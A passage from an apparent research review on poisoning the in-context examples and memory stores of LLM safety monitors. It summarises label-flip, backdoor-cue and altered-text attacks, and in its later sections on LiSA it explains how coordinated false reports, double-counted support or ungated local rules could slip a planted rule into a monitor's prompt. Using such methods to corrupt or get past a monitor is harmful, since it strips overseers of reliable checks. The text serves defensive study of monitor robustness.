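*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) concludes that a few examples with wrong labels cannot override what the labels mean to a small model. The study covered eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to eight examples. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. But that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and those two labels always differ. Any model would therefore score zero, even one that copied the flipped labels every time.

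The accuracy figures in the same paper are more useful, and they support the opposite conclusion. These are some of the results for hate speech, where the two answers were HATE and NOT_HATE.

| Model | Accuracy with no examples | With eight correct labels | With eight flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 40.5% | 75.2% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
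| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.3% | 78.1% | 36.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.9% | 69.1% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62.8% | 75.1% | 43.1% |

The base version of Llama, which has had no instruction tuning, was right 34.6% of the time with flipped labels, so about 65% of its answers matched the flipped labels. Changing only the labels changed its accuracy by 41 points, compared with 13 for the instruction-tuned version. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, since Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model lost far more accuracy than the 4-billion one. The base Llama model's accuracy fell sharply as the number of flipped examples increased, from 63.6% with one to 50.1% with four and 34.6% with eight.

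The accuracy without examples, shown in the first column, only partly indicates the strength of a model's prior. The two models with the largest swings did poorly without examples, as a weak prior would suggest. But on film reviews, the base Llama model scored 90.5% without examples and still fell to 37.4% with eight flipped ones. A model can be right on nearly every case by a small margin, and examples only have to overcome that margin. An operator therefore can't infer from good zero-shot accuracy that stored labels have little influence.

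### When every example has the same label

Randomly chosen examples usually include both labels, but a retrieval system can easily return examples that all have the same one. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested this case. In the main task, the model reads a short description and answers "dog" or "cat". The test cases described dogs. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters were right at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had balanced labels.

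These figures count only descriptions of dogs, for which the label in the prompt is always wrong. On an even mix of dogs and cats, a model that always output "cat" would score 50%. But the dogs-only count is the relevant one for a monitor, because if every example in its prompt is labeled "allow", the concern is how it handles harmful cases.

Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time with seven "cat" examples and one "dog" example, and 0% of the time with eight "cat" examples. Liu suggests that the model treats the labels in the examples as the complete list of possible answers, so removing the last example of a label also removes that label as an option. A version with four animals supports this. The probability of "dog" was 1.6 to 9.4 times lower when the examples covered only the other three animals than when the examples were balanced.

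Liu also examined Llama-3.2-1B with a method that reads off the highest-scoring answer at each layer of the network. Even when all the examples had the wrong label, the right answer almost always scored highest in the middle layers, but a wrong answer scored highest in the later ones. This means the model had computed the correct answer before the examples overrode it.

The position of an example had an equally large effect. One correct example placed just before the test case raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example placed first changed nothing. Kossen and colleagues had found a milder form of this effect in larger models. When they switched between normal and flipped labels partway through a prompt, the models favoured whichever mapping came last. An example's weight in the formula therefore depends on its position, and the order in which a monitor lists its retrieved cases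 can change the verdict.

These numbers may not apply directly to a monitor. The tasks are toy problems, such as telling dogs from cats or hot from cold. Most deployed monitors are also instruction-tuned and receive their prompts in a chat template, the fixed format that separates instructions from user text. In that format, the gap between balanced and one-label examples shrank to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with one-label examples than with balanced ones. A monitor's instructions also usually name both verdicts, which may make the model less likely to ignore one of them.

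### Why retrieval raises the stakes

Min and colleagues picked their examples at random. Most monitors instead retrieve examples similar to the input, and the labels on those examples affect the output more. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina, Schick and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of choosing 16 examples for 15 models of up to 30 billion parameters. Similar examples gave the best results by a wide margin. Randomising the labels on those examples significantly reduced performance on almost every dataset the researchers checked.

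*Z-ICL* (2022) describes the same pattern as a "copying effect". A model tends to repeat the label of any example that closely resembles the test case, whether or not that label is right. Replacing correct labels with random ones made a bigger difference when the prompt used the nearest examples than when it used randomly chosen ones. So the 2022 finding that random labels barely hurt is least reliable for monitors that retrieve the nearest examples, as most do.

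Similar cases also tend to share a label, so retrieval pushes prompts towards the one-sided condition in Liu's experiment. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, measured this on three sets of political texts. For sentences from party manifestos, with 8 examples retrieved for each, the most common label accounted for 52.5% of the retrieved examples, although the task had 49 possible labels. The share was 70.0% for news reports of US protests (10 examples each) and 75.9% for reports of political violence in Pakistan (20 each). A one-sided prompt is therefore not in itself a sign that a monitor has been poisoned, because a routine request may retrieve only approvals from an unpoisoned store.

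Mishra and colleagues then tested how much of the benefit of retrieval comes from those labels alone. They compared a simple vote among the retrieved examples, with no language model, with a full prompt to Mistral-7B containing the same examples and written definitions. The vote gave about three quarters of the full prompt's improvement on manifestos and about nine tenths on political violence. When all the retrieved examples had the same label, the vote was at least as accurate as the language models. On manifestos, it was right in 93.8% of these cases, compared with 83.1% for Mistral and 89.2% for Llama-3.3-70B.

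When the stored labels are honest and a case's neighbours all share one label, a model that gives a different label is usually wrong. Tuning a monitor on a clean store will therefore raise its accuracy as it learns to follow its neighbours more closely. The same tuning will also make the monitor easier to mislead with a small cluster of planted cases, and a test on clean data cannot reveal this weakness.

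### Written rules against wrong labels

A monitor's prompt usually contains both a written policy and examples. Mishra and colleagues tested whether the model follows the policy when the two conflict. They swapped a pair of labels on the retrieved examples, keeping the texts and their order the same, and counted how many of the cases that the model had placed in one of the two categories moved to the other. They ran the test once with only the swapped examples and once with the original definitions added. The table gives the share of cases that moved.

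| Labels swapped | Model | Examples only | Definitions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and environmentalism | Mistral-7B | 45% | 26% |
| Welfare and environmentalism | Llama-3.3-70B | 71% | 9% |
| Protest and rally | Mistral-7B | 64% | 44% |
| Protest and rally | Llama-3.3-70B | 69% | 20% |
| Assassination and terrorism | Mistral-7B | 70% | 65% |
| Assassination and terrorism | Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 79% |

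Both models are instruction-tuned and received their prompts through chat templates, so neither instruction tuning nor a chat template prevents a model from following wrong labels. In every row without definitions, the larger model followed the swapped examples at least as often as the smaller one. But it made much better use of the definitions on two of the three tasks. On manifestos, the definitions cut its share of changed answers from 71% to 9%.

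The definitions barely helped on political violence, possibly because the line between assassination and terrorism is partly a convention. Many killings could fit either label, whereas a sentence about pensions is plainly not about the environment. However, the violence task also used the most examples, 20 compared with 8, and its examples agreed with each other most often. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and all of them would make a monitor more vulnerable.

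A written rule is also weak when it has to change what a familiar label means. Mishra's group gave models no examples and attached each definition to a different label. On protest reports, Mistral kept to the original meaning 55.8% of the time and followed the new definition only 10.8% of the time. On a smaller sample of manifesto sentences, Llama-3.3-70B kept to the original meaning 49.5% of the time and never followed the new one. When the group relabelled the retrieved examples to match new definitions, the models followed those definitions far more often. An operator who edits a monitor's policy but leaves old cases in the store may therefore still get verdicts that follow the old policy.

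Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, found that models confidently apply incorrect definitions supplied in a prompt, and they warn against relying too heavily on confidence scores. This is hard to reconcile fully with the earlier finding, though the outcome may depend on how openly the definition contradicts the label's name. Either way, a confident verdict is poor evidence that the monitor has applied the right rule.

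### From topic labels to safety verdicts

The Class-RAG paper reports the closest test on an actual safety classifier. Chen, Shen and colleagues flipped every label in the store, removed the written explanations and reran the test set. The classifier's answer changed from "safe" to "unsafe" on 99.49% of the safe prompts, but from "unsafe" to "safe" on only 12.29% of the unsafe ones.

Class-RAG reserves places for each label, so the classifier's prompt contained two examples with each label both before and after the flip. If all four had carried equal weight, they would have cancelled out both times. The classifier must have given more weight to the examples that best matched the prompt it was classifying, as the copying effect predicts, so showing it both labels did not protect it.

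Chen, Shen and colleagues attribute the difference between safe and unsafe prompts to the safety training of the underlying Llama 3 model, which gave it a firm concept of unsafe content. Their own fine-tuning may have contributed, because the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts. The task was also easy, since the classifier scored perfectly with correct labels. The 12.29% therefore applies to clear harms that the model could already recognize well, and the rate could be much higher for subtler ones. The 99.49% may overstate the risk for other monitors, because this classifier was trained to rely on retrieved examples.

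Used as rough estimates of c in the simple loop model, these figures imply that wrong "refuse" labels would last much longer than wrong "allow" labels in a monitor that stores its own verdicts. For harmless cases, c is about 99.5%, so a batch of wrong "refuse" labels would take about 135 generations to shrink by half. For harmful cases, c is about 12%, so nearly nine tenths of the wrong "allow" labels would disappear in one generation. Class-RAG does not store its own verdicts, and the experiment corrupted all four retrieved examples at once. Still, the results suggest that for obvious harms, an attacker could much more easily make such a monitor refuse harmless requests than approve harmful ones.

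That asymmetry probably disappears for local policy. A model can't know from its training which accountant has permission to receive customer records, or which hospital staff may open the lab database. Either verdict is plausible, so the model's prior is weak and its verdict depends largely on the examples. Wei and colleagues tested something similar when they replaced meaningful labels with "foo" and "bar". OpenAI's code-davinci-002 still scored above 80% on hate speech, although it could learn what the labels meant only from the examples. A capable model will learn a firm's private rules from its stored cases in the same way, and it will learn a planted rule just as readily.

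Local rules are also a main reason for having an example store, so builders tend to rely on stored cases where the prior offers least protection. A moderation system can depend heavily on these cases. In *Case as Judge* (2026), enlarging the store from 1,000 to 40,000 cases, with no change to the model, raised macro-F1, a score that weights all labels equally, from 64.0% to 83.8%.

Gaps in the evidence make it hard to estimate c for a monitor built today. Most of these experiments corrupt all the labels, or every label in a chosen pair, and Mishra and colleagues say that theirs cannot show how a model reacts to a single mislabelled example. An attacker may be able to corrupt only one or two examples, but could perhaps craft them to have more effect than an ordinary labelling error.

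The other gap is the age and size of the models tested. A limited search found no test of relabelled examples on GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, and the largest model in the recent studies here is Llama-3.3-70B. Extrapolating from these results is risky because the known trends conflict. Larger models have generally been better at learning a mapping from examples, which would make wrong labels more dangerous. But they also seem to make better use of written definitions, and instruction tuning and safety training often strengthen the prior. Frontier models are very large and have had extensive training of both kinds, so their c could be higher or lower than any figure above. Within the same monitor, c may also differ between obvious harms and local rules, so an operator would need to measure it separately for each.

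## What studies of poisoned demonstrations found

The label changes in the experiments above resemble careless or random mistakes. An attacker can choose which examples to change and test the changes on a model beforehand, and may not need a wrong label. Most research on deliberate poisoning of demonstrations uses ordinary text classifiers. These classifiers are closer to a monitor than the task agents attacked in AgentPoison and MINJA are, because a successful attack causes a wrong label instead of a wrong action.

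### Altered text with correct labels

In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested ICLPoison, an attack that leaves every label correct and makes at most five small changes to the text of each example. It assumes an attacker who can edit part of a pool of examples but doesn't know the victim model, the prompt format or the cases the model will classify. Each prompt contained five examples drawn at random from the pool. The tasks were to classify film reviews and poems by sentiment, tweets by emotion, news by topic and sentences by whether they were grammatical.

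Altering the whole pool of demonstrations cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy on film reviews from 88.6% to between 18.5% and 26.8%, depending on the kind of edit. Random labels lowered it only to 82.1%. Guessing between the two labels would score 50%, so the model must have either reversed many of its answers or often failed to give a valid label, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. Software could catch a monitor's invalid verdicts, but reversed ones would look normal.

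For that result, He and colleagues prepared the edits on the same model they attacked, which gives the attacker more knowledge than the paper's stated assumptions allow. Their GPT-4 test is closer to those assumptions because they prepared the edits on Llama 2 7B, without access to GPT-4's internals. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent, with a range for the three kinds of edit.

| Task | Clean examples | Random labels | Altered text, correct labels |
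|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95.1 | 92.5 | 81.5–86.1 |
| News topics | 90.4 | 87.3 | 83.1–84.7 |
| Grammar | 85.8 | 82.1 | 69.6–75.8 |
| Emotions in tweets | 84.9 | 81.7 | 78.1–80.9 |
| Poems | 72.4 | 63.8 | 56.7–60.9 |

The altered text lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for random labels. Every kind of edit lowered accuracy more than random labels did on every task. On film reviews, the most damaging edits raised GPT-4's error rate from 4.9% to 18.5%.

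An attacker would rarely control the whole pool. In a further test on film reviews, altering a random 10% of the pool lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy by more than 7%, and altering 20% lowered it by 15%. With a poison rate of 10% of the pool, few prompts contain a majority of altered examples:

$$P(\text{at least }3\text{ of }5) = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.1^{j}\, 0.9^{5-j} \approx 0.009$$

Even if the model failed every time it read such a prompt, accuracy would fall by less than one point, so most of the damage must have come from prompts with only one or two altered examples among five. The label-swapping experiments could not show whether a single bad example matters, but this result suggests that a carefully prepared one can. An operator therefore can't rely on good examples to offset a bad one.

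Checking labels would not catch any of this, because every label is right. Checking the text is harder. He and colleagues measured how conspicuous their edits were using perplexity, a score for how unlikely a text is according to a language model. For film reviews, the average score rose from 5.48 to 6.66 for the least conspicuous edits and to 7.75 for the most conspicuous. Perplexity only approximates human judgement, and a careful reader might notice a strange word that barely affects the score.

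Paraphrasing the poisoned reviews with GPT-4 helped most when the edits were easiest to spot. It raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 20.4% to 80.2% for the most conspicuous edits, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% for the least conspicuous.

### A cue that ordinary tests miss

ICLPoison makes a classifier less accurate overall, so an operator who reruns a set of known cases should notice. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested ICLAttack, a backdoor attack that such a check would miss. Some demonstrations contain a hidden cue that appears only alongside one label. The model learns the association and then tends to give that label to any case containing the cue.

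Zhao and colleagues assumed an attacker who builds the entire set of demonstrations, while users can only submit cases. One of their scenarios is a spam-detection service run by a third party. An attacker like this has far more access than a customer who can add a few items to a store. Each prompt held about 10 to 12 demonstrations, four to six of which contained the cue, and every label was correct.

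The clearest results are for film reviews. With poisoned demonstrations, 15 models with 1.3 to 180 billion parameters labeled between 85.2% and 99.8% of positive reviews as negative when the reviews contained the cue. Zhao and colleagues also tested three models with the cue in the reviews but clean demonstrations. These models labeled at most 2.6% of the positive reviews as negative, so the cue had little effect without the poisoned demonstrations.

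On reviews without the cue, accuracy either rose or fell by less than one point on 14 of the 15 models. The test set has 1,821 reviews, which gives a margin of error of about 1.4 points when accuracy is 90%. An auditor could easily mistake such a small fall for chance. A larger test set would not help much unless it contained the cue, which the auditor doesn't know.

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose in *ICLShield* that a model learns the real task and the backdoor at the same time from the same demonstrations, and that both influence its answer. This would explain why ordinary accuracy holds up, since the poisoned demonstrations still teach the task properly. If they are right, good performance on ordinary cases is no evidence that the demonstrations are safe.

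The same attack on offensive posts seems even more relevant to a monitor, because it aimed to get them labelled "not offensive". It succeeded on every offensive post with seven of ten models, and on at least 89.5% with the other three. However, it is unclear how many of these misses the attack caused, because the models may already have been missing many offensive posts when given clean demonstrations. The percentages Zhao and colleagues report fit a test set of 858 posts, 239 of them offensive. A classifier that labelled every post "not offensive" would be right 72.1% of the time on such a set, and the ten models scored only 69.6% to 76.7% with clean demonstrations.

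ICLAttack's success rate on one model fell from 99.8% to 36.2% when the cue was moved to a different place in the text, and to 19.8% when its position was random. On film reviews, success stayed above 90% once more than four demonstrations contained the cue. Many monitors retrieve four examples or fewer, and it is uncertain whether two poisoned examples out of four would work as well as five out of twelve. Adding defensive examples to the prompt only lowered the average success rate on five models from 94.3% to 83.7%.

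No single item in such a set has to look wrong, because the harm lies in a pattern across several items. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in fine-tuning, where a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor by itself but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. Clean examples can help the model learn which feature of the poisoned ones matters. The result may not carry over to demonstrations, but it gives reviewers a reason to examine stored items together as well as one by one.

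### Attacks on retrieved examples

Zhao and colleagues let the attacker supply the examples, while He and colleagues drew them at random. Most monitors instead retrieve stored examples similar to the case being judged. *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) compared random selection with three retrieval programs and also tested a hybrid that blends the model's answer with a vote among the nearest stored examples. The main tests used Llama 2 7B, eight examples per prompt and six tasks, including classifying sentiment and question types and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

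Yu and colleagues report an "attack success rate", which they define as the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes. If accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, the rate is 50%. The table gives this rate in percent, averaged over the six tasks, with a range across the three retrieval programs. The top row also averages over three attacks.

| What the attacker changed | Random examples | Retrieved examples | Hybrid with a vote |
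|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the case to classify | 59.0 | 54.1–54.9 | 56.6 |
| Text of the demonstrations | 24.1 | 27.7–31.5 | 77.2 |
| Labels of the demonstrations | 88.8 | 88.9–91.2 | 65.2 |
| Labels, in a more restricted attack | 59.8 | 53.0–56.4 | 61.4 |
| Half the pool, replaced with unrelated examples | 4.0 | 4.8–6.4 | 6.1 |

Retrieval gave some protection when the attacker disguised the case itself, probably because similar examples helped the model classify it. But relying on those examples made the model more vulnerable when the attacker altered their text. Under that attack, accuracy fell from 83.2% to about 57% for the retrieval program with the best clean accuracy, and from 79.9% to about 61% for random selection. Adding retrieval to help a monitor handle disguised requests might therefore make it more vulnerable to planted examples.

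The evidence that retrieval is more vulnerable than random selection to these attacks is mixed. When the attacker altered the demonstrations' text, retrieval lost less accuracy than random selection on one of the two sets of film reviews and more on the other. In the restricted label attack, it did better on three tasks and worse on the other three. Averaged over all three attacks on demonstrations, the retrieval programs ranged from half a point better than random selection to a point and a half worse. The largest of these disadvantages is smaller than the 2% increase in the paper's abstract.

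The hybrid lost 77.2% of its accuracy when the demonstrations' text changed, much more than any other system. Yu and colleagues suggest that the edits shifted examples' positions relative to their neighbours, which changed the vote. The hybrid was less vulnerable than the others to the unrestricted label attack, so adding a vote to a monitor could make it more resistant to planted examples with changed labels but less resistant to those with changed text.

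Replacing half the pool with unrelated examples lowered accuracy by only about 4% to 6% of its original level. In ICLPoison, altering a tenth of the pool lowered it more. The experiments used different tasks and selection methods, but the comparison shows why it is hard to judge danger from a poison rate without knowing what the poisoned items contain.

All these attacks except the replacement of half the pool targeted a particular model, which makes a strong assumption about the attacker's access. Yu and colleagues also reused them on other models, with sentence pairs as the task. Most reduced accuracy by 15% to 40% of its original value on models of similar size, but the attack on the demonstrations' text did not transfer at all. ICLPoison's altered text did transfer to GPT-4 and other open models. Because the studies used different methods and tasks, they do not establish how much less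 effective an attack is when the attacker does not know which model a monitor runs on.

### Few studies poison a judge's own examples

A judge is a language model that scores or labels the output of other models, and a monitor is a judge of safety, so research on judges should be the best source of evidence about monitors. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) searched 863 works and selected 45 for review. Demonstrations barely feature in the attacks it found, even though its formal definition of a judge includes them as part of the input.

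Eight of the nine attack studies in the review target the judge by poisoning its training data, changing its written scoring rules or manipulating the text it assesses. Only the ninth poisons demonstrations, but its target is a model that writes programs for robots and other systems, and the attacker uses the judge to prepare the examples. So none of the nine measures what happens when someone poisons the examples in a judge's own prompt. The review searched for the phrase "LLM-as-a-Judge" together with security terms, so it may have missed work on systems that their builders call guards or monitors.

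One of the eight studies is still relevant to stores that hold written rules. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack in which someone edits only the judge's rubric, its scoring instructions. The edited rubrics kept the judge's agreement with a trusted benchmark at about 0.85 but lowered its accuracy on the targeted harmlessness tasks by up to 27.9%. Independent evaluators rated the harmful rubrics higher in quality than the originals. A reviewer who approves stored rules because they are clear and perform well on a standard test could therefore approve a harmful one.

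Poisoning through training has received more attention. In *BadJudge* (2025), poisoning 1% of a judge's training data raised the scores the judge gave the attacker's model from 1.4 to 4.6 out of 5. *Rapid Poison* (2026) covers attacks on the data used to retrain safety monitors after new jailbreaks. Poison rates in training data can't be compared with the poisoned share of an example store, because one training item can influence every later case.

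### How far the results apply to a monitor today

The models in these experiments are old. ICLAttack's main tests used models released between 2021 and 2023, such as OPT and Falcon. GPT-4 is the strongest model in any of the three classification studies, and only He and colleagues tested it as a classifier. Zhao and colleagues reported a 92.67% success rate on GPT-4, but the task was writing summaries, and they changed the labels and instructions as well as adding the cue.

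Poisoned demonstrations seem to harm stronger models less. When He and colleagues reused edits prepared on Llama 2 7B, other open models' accuracy on film reviews fell by over 30%, while GPT-4's fell by 9 to 14 points. Yu and colleagues found that transferred attacks did about 6% less damage to Llama 2 70B than to the 13-billion-parameter version. The trend is not reliable, since Mixtral, a larger relative of Mistral 7B that processes each piece of text with only a few specialised parts of its network, was no more robust than the smaller model and sometimes less so.

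*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) found that demonstrations still influence newer models. Harmful demonstrations had more effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5 as the number and share of these demonstrations in the prompt increased. The study tested attacks that make models produce harmful content, not attacks that make a monitor misjudge a case.

Another recent result shows that a figure measured on one model may not hold for another. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave eight safety judges the same harmful replies with and without a short piece of added text. One addition changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude's. Rewording the grading instructions cut GPT-4o-mini's rate roughly tenfold. The study changed the text being judged, not the demonstrations, but there is no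 obvious reason to expect models to react more alike to poisoned demonstrations.

In *From Theory to Practice*, Jhuma and Faisal (2025) applied the idea behind ICLPoison to tweets about a respiratory virus and report that altered examples changed 67% of the predicted labels. They also mention that a placeholder function simulated the predictions "for demonstration purposes", so the figure may not describe a real language model.

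A deployed monitor could be more or less vulnerable than the classifiers in these experiments. Most of the attackers had more control or knowledge than a customer filing complaints would have, and the classifiers had little or no written policy to counter the examples. Both differences suggest that poisoning would affect a real monitor less. But a monitor that retrieves only two or three close matches may give each one more weight than a classifier gives one of twelve. Its operators also care most about rare harmful cases, which an average over film reviews doesn't measure. ICLPoison's 10-point fall on GPT-4 can't be reliably converted into a missed-harm rate.

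A better test would not be hard to build from *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), which uses the same collection of offensive posts as ICLAttack. It compares models' answers to the same question with and without five retrieved, labelled examples, which consistently helped one model, Jev. Poisoning one or two of the five examples and counting the additional offensive posts that get through would directly measure the damage, including the damage from a single bad example.

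## Tests on monitors with corrupted memories

Besides the label-flipping test on Class-RAG, two 2026 studies each corrupted a working safety monitor's memory and measured its verdicts. One flipped the labels on user reports before they reached LiSA, which turns such reports into general rules. The other planted items in the memory of Membrane, which stores reasons to block a request alongside reasons to permit a similar one. In both studies the designers tested their own system, so they may have missed attacks an outsider would think of.

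### LiSA's simulated deployment

Kim and colleagues simulated a deployment by giving a monitor a new batch of cases each day. In two of their three benchmarks, PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, the monitor judges whether someone may share a piece of information in particular circumstances. These each supplied 50 cases a day for ten days, while the third, AgentHarm, supplied 60 a day for five days. At the end of each day, the monitor received a report on every case it had got wrong and updated its memory. The researchers then tested it on a fixed set of 500 cases for each privacy benchmark and 116 for AgentHarm, none of which ever entered the memory.

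To imitate unreliable users, Kim and colleagues flipped each report's label with a fixed probability. They also adapted Synapse and ReasoningBank, originally memory designs for task agents, to give allow-or-refuse verdicts. The table shows the final macro-F1 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the monitor, averaged over the three benchmarks and five runs. The last column shows how much of each memory's benefit disappeared when a fifth of the labels were flipped.

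| What the monitor stored | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | Benefit lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 | – |
| Checklists (AGrail) | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 | 64% |
| Single cases (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 | 38% |
| General rules (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 | 67% |
| General and local rules, with a gate (LiSA) | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 31% |

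AGrail's score fell by only 0.025, but that was most of what it had gained from its memory. ReasoningBank lost two thirds of a much larger gain. Even with many wrong labels in memory, every system still did better on average than the monitor with no memory. However, macro-F1 combines both kinds of error, and Kim and colleagues do not say whether the flips caused more missed harm or more false refusals.

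The flips also differ from what a hostile user would do. The monitor received reports only on its mistakes, and with two possible labels, flipping the correct label restores the monitor's original verdict. Each flipped report therefore confirmed one of the monitor's mistakes. Someone trying to get a refusal overturned would report a correct verdict as wrong, which this simulation never includes.

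### Why a wrong rule reaches further than a wrong case

With no flipped labels, ReasoningBank's rules beat Synapse's single cases by 0.045. The rules led by 0.004 with 10% of labels flipped and trailed by 0.006 with 20% flipped, but these two gaps are too small to show which was better. The decline from no flips to 20% is more informative, with the rules losing 0.079 and the cases 0.028.

Suppose a mistaken report says that the office monitor should have allowed an email sending customer records to an unauthorised accountant. A memory that stores individual cases would keep that email and retrieve it when the monitor checks similar ones. The model reading it could still notice that a new email had a different recipient or contained different records. If a model instead turned the report into a general rule, it might conclude that customer records may go to outside professionals. That rule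 would also apply to lawyers, recruiters and consultants, and it would omit the details that might have shown why the original case did not fit a new email.

LiSA encourages this kind of generalisation by instructing the model to write concise, reusable rules and to avoid names and case-specific wording. Generalisation is also why the rules help when reports are few. The test cases came from different scenarios than the reported ones, so a monitor needed to generalise to do well.

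Rules can be faulty even when the evidence behind them is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 repeatedly condense correct solutions to visual puzzles into written lessons. On 33 puzzles that the model could solve without a memory, its average accuracy fell from 58.5% with no lessons to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. One cause was that the model left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, so the lesson interfered with neighbouring tasks. In a smaller test on 19 puzzles, accuracy stayed at 100% when the model condensed all the solutions in one pass, but fell to 52.6% when it updated its lessons after each puzzle.

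Wang and colleagues also found that raw records worked better than rules. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that stored records of past tasks succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored rules drawn from such records. The records did better in seven of the nine combinations. Both studies tested task agents, and neither involved an attacker. On LiSA's privacy and safety cases, by contrast, the rules did better as long as the labels were correct.

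The quality of the model that writes the rules may explain part of the difference. LiSA used the large Gemini 3.1 Pro to write rules for the smaller monitor. When Kim and colleagues instead used Flash-Lite, the same model as the monitor, the score fell from 0.962 to 0.915 even though every report was correct. Flipping a fifth of the reports had lowered it to 0.917. An operator who uses a cheaper model to write the rules could therefore lose as much accuracy as one whose users are wrong a fifth of the time.

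### How LiSA decides when to trust a rule

A rule with one supporting report and no contradictions has a perfect record but very little evidence. LiSA therefore scores each general rule on both its record and the amount of evidence behind it, and adds the rule to the monitor's prompt only if the score reaches 0.55.

Let θ be the probability that the rule gives the right label on a future case. LiSA starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each supporting report then multiplies the likelihood of θ by θ, and each contradicting report multiplies it by 1 − θ. After s supporting and c contradicting reports, the distribution is

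$$p(\theta \mid s,c) \propto \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{c}$$

which statisticians call Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). The score q is the lower 5% quantile of this distribution, meaning the value that θ has only a 5% chance of falling below:

$$\Pr(\theta < q \mid s,c) = 0.05$$

With no contradictions, the density is (s + 1)θˢ, and the probability that θ is below q is q to the power s + 1. The score is then easy to calculate:

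$$q^{\,s+1} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 0.05^{1/(s+1)}$$

| Supporting reports, none contradicting | Score | Enters the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.224 | No |
| 2 | 0.368 | No |
| 3 | 0.473 | No |
| 4 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0.607 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.762 | Yes |

One contradicting report is enough to keep out a rule that has five supporting reports, because together they give a score of 0.479. It takes seven supporting reports to outweigh that one contradiction.

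Kim and colleagues tested the gate by changing only how LiSA chose which general rules to show the monitor. With 20% of labels flipped, the score was 0.854 when every retrieved rule entered the prompt. It rose to 0.883 when the system judged rules by the plain share of reports that supported them, and to 0.917 when it used the lower quantile. The plain share helped less because it rates a rule supported by its only report as highly as one supported by all fifty of its reports.

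When 20% of labels were flipped, LiSA without the gate did no better than ReasoningBank, which scored 0.857. With correct labels, removing the gate lowered LiSA's score only from 0.962 to 0.959. An operator who tested the gate only with correct labels might reasonably conclude that it was useless and remove it.

### Five reports from one person

The formula assumes that each report is separate evidence about the rule. Random flips satisfy that assumption. If each report has a 20% chance of being wrong independently of the others, the chance that five particular reports are all wrong is

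$$0.2^{5} = 0.00032$$

or about 1 in 3,000. A person who files five false reports produces the same result every time. If nobody contradicts them, the rule scores 0.607 and enters the prompt. LiSA's good performance with random flips therefore says little about how it would handle a coordinated campaign. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reports in a real deployment may be correlated or systematically wrong.

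One remedy is to count sources instead of reports. If all five reports come from one person and count once, then s is 1, the score is 0.224, and the rule does not pass. The operator needs a reliable record of who filed each report, and an attacker with five accounts can still get a rule passed if the system treats the accounts as separate people. Counting sources would also block rules based only on one honest reviewer's work, even if that reviewer diligently files most of an organisation's corrections.

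*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a related monitor that learns from its own verdicts. Storing all of them raised accuracy on ambiguous actions by about 2 percentage points, while storing only those on which two judges agreed raised it by 13. The test involved ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate poisoning, and two models that read the same misleading text might well agree on the wrong answer.

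When LiSA turns a day's reports into rules, it counts every report that day with the same label as a rule as support for that rule, whatever the report's subject, and every other report as a contradiction. Suppose a day brings seven corrections to "allow" and one to "refuse". Every new "allow" rule then starts with seven reports for it and one against, which gives a score of 0.571. If one of the seven is false, the rule based on it could enter the prompt at once, supported by six honest reports about other things.

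LiSA also adds the counts together when it merges similar rules, so two similar rules from the same day would count the same reports twice. Kim and colleagues print one rule with 170 supporting reports and a score of 0.964. A privacy benchmark supplied only 500 cases over the whole simulation, and users reported only the monitor's mistakes. For all 170 reports to be different, the monitor would have had to get more than a third of the cases wrong, so LiSA probably counted some reports several times.

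Some rules in the prompt also bypass the gate. When LiSA finds a group of similar cases that includes both labels, it writes a local rule for each side. These rules skip the gate because they are meant to warn the monitor that similar cases can have different answers. Removing them lowered LiSA's clean score from 0.962 to 0.931. But a group needs only one case with each label, so one false report that closely resembles an honest one can produce a pair of local rules. The monitor would still see the rule for the honest side and the report counts.

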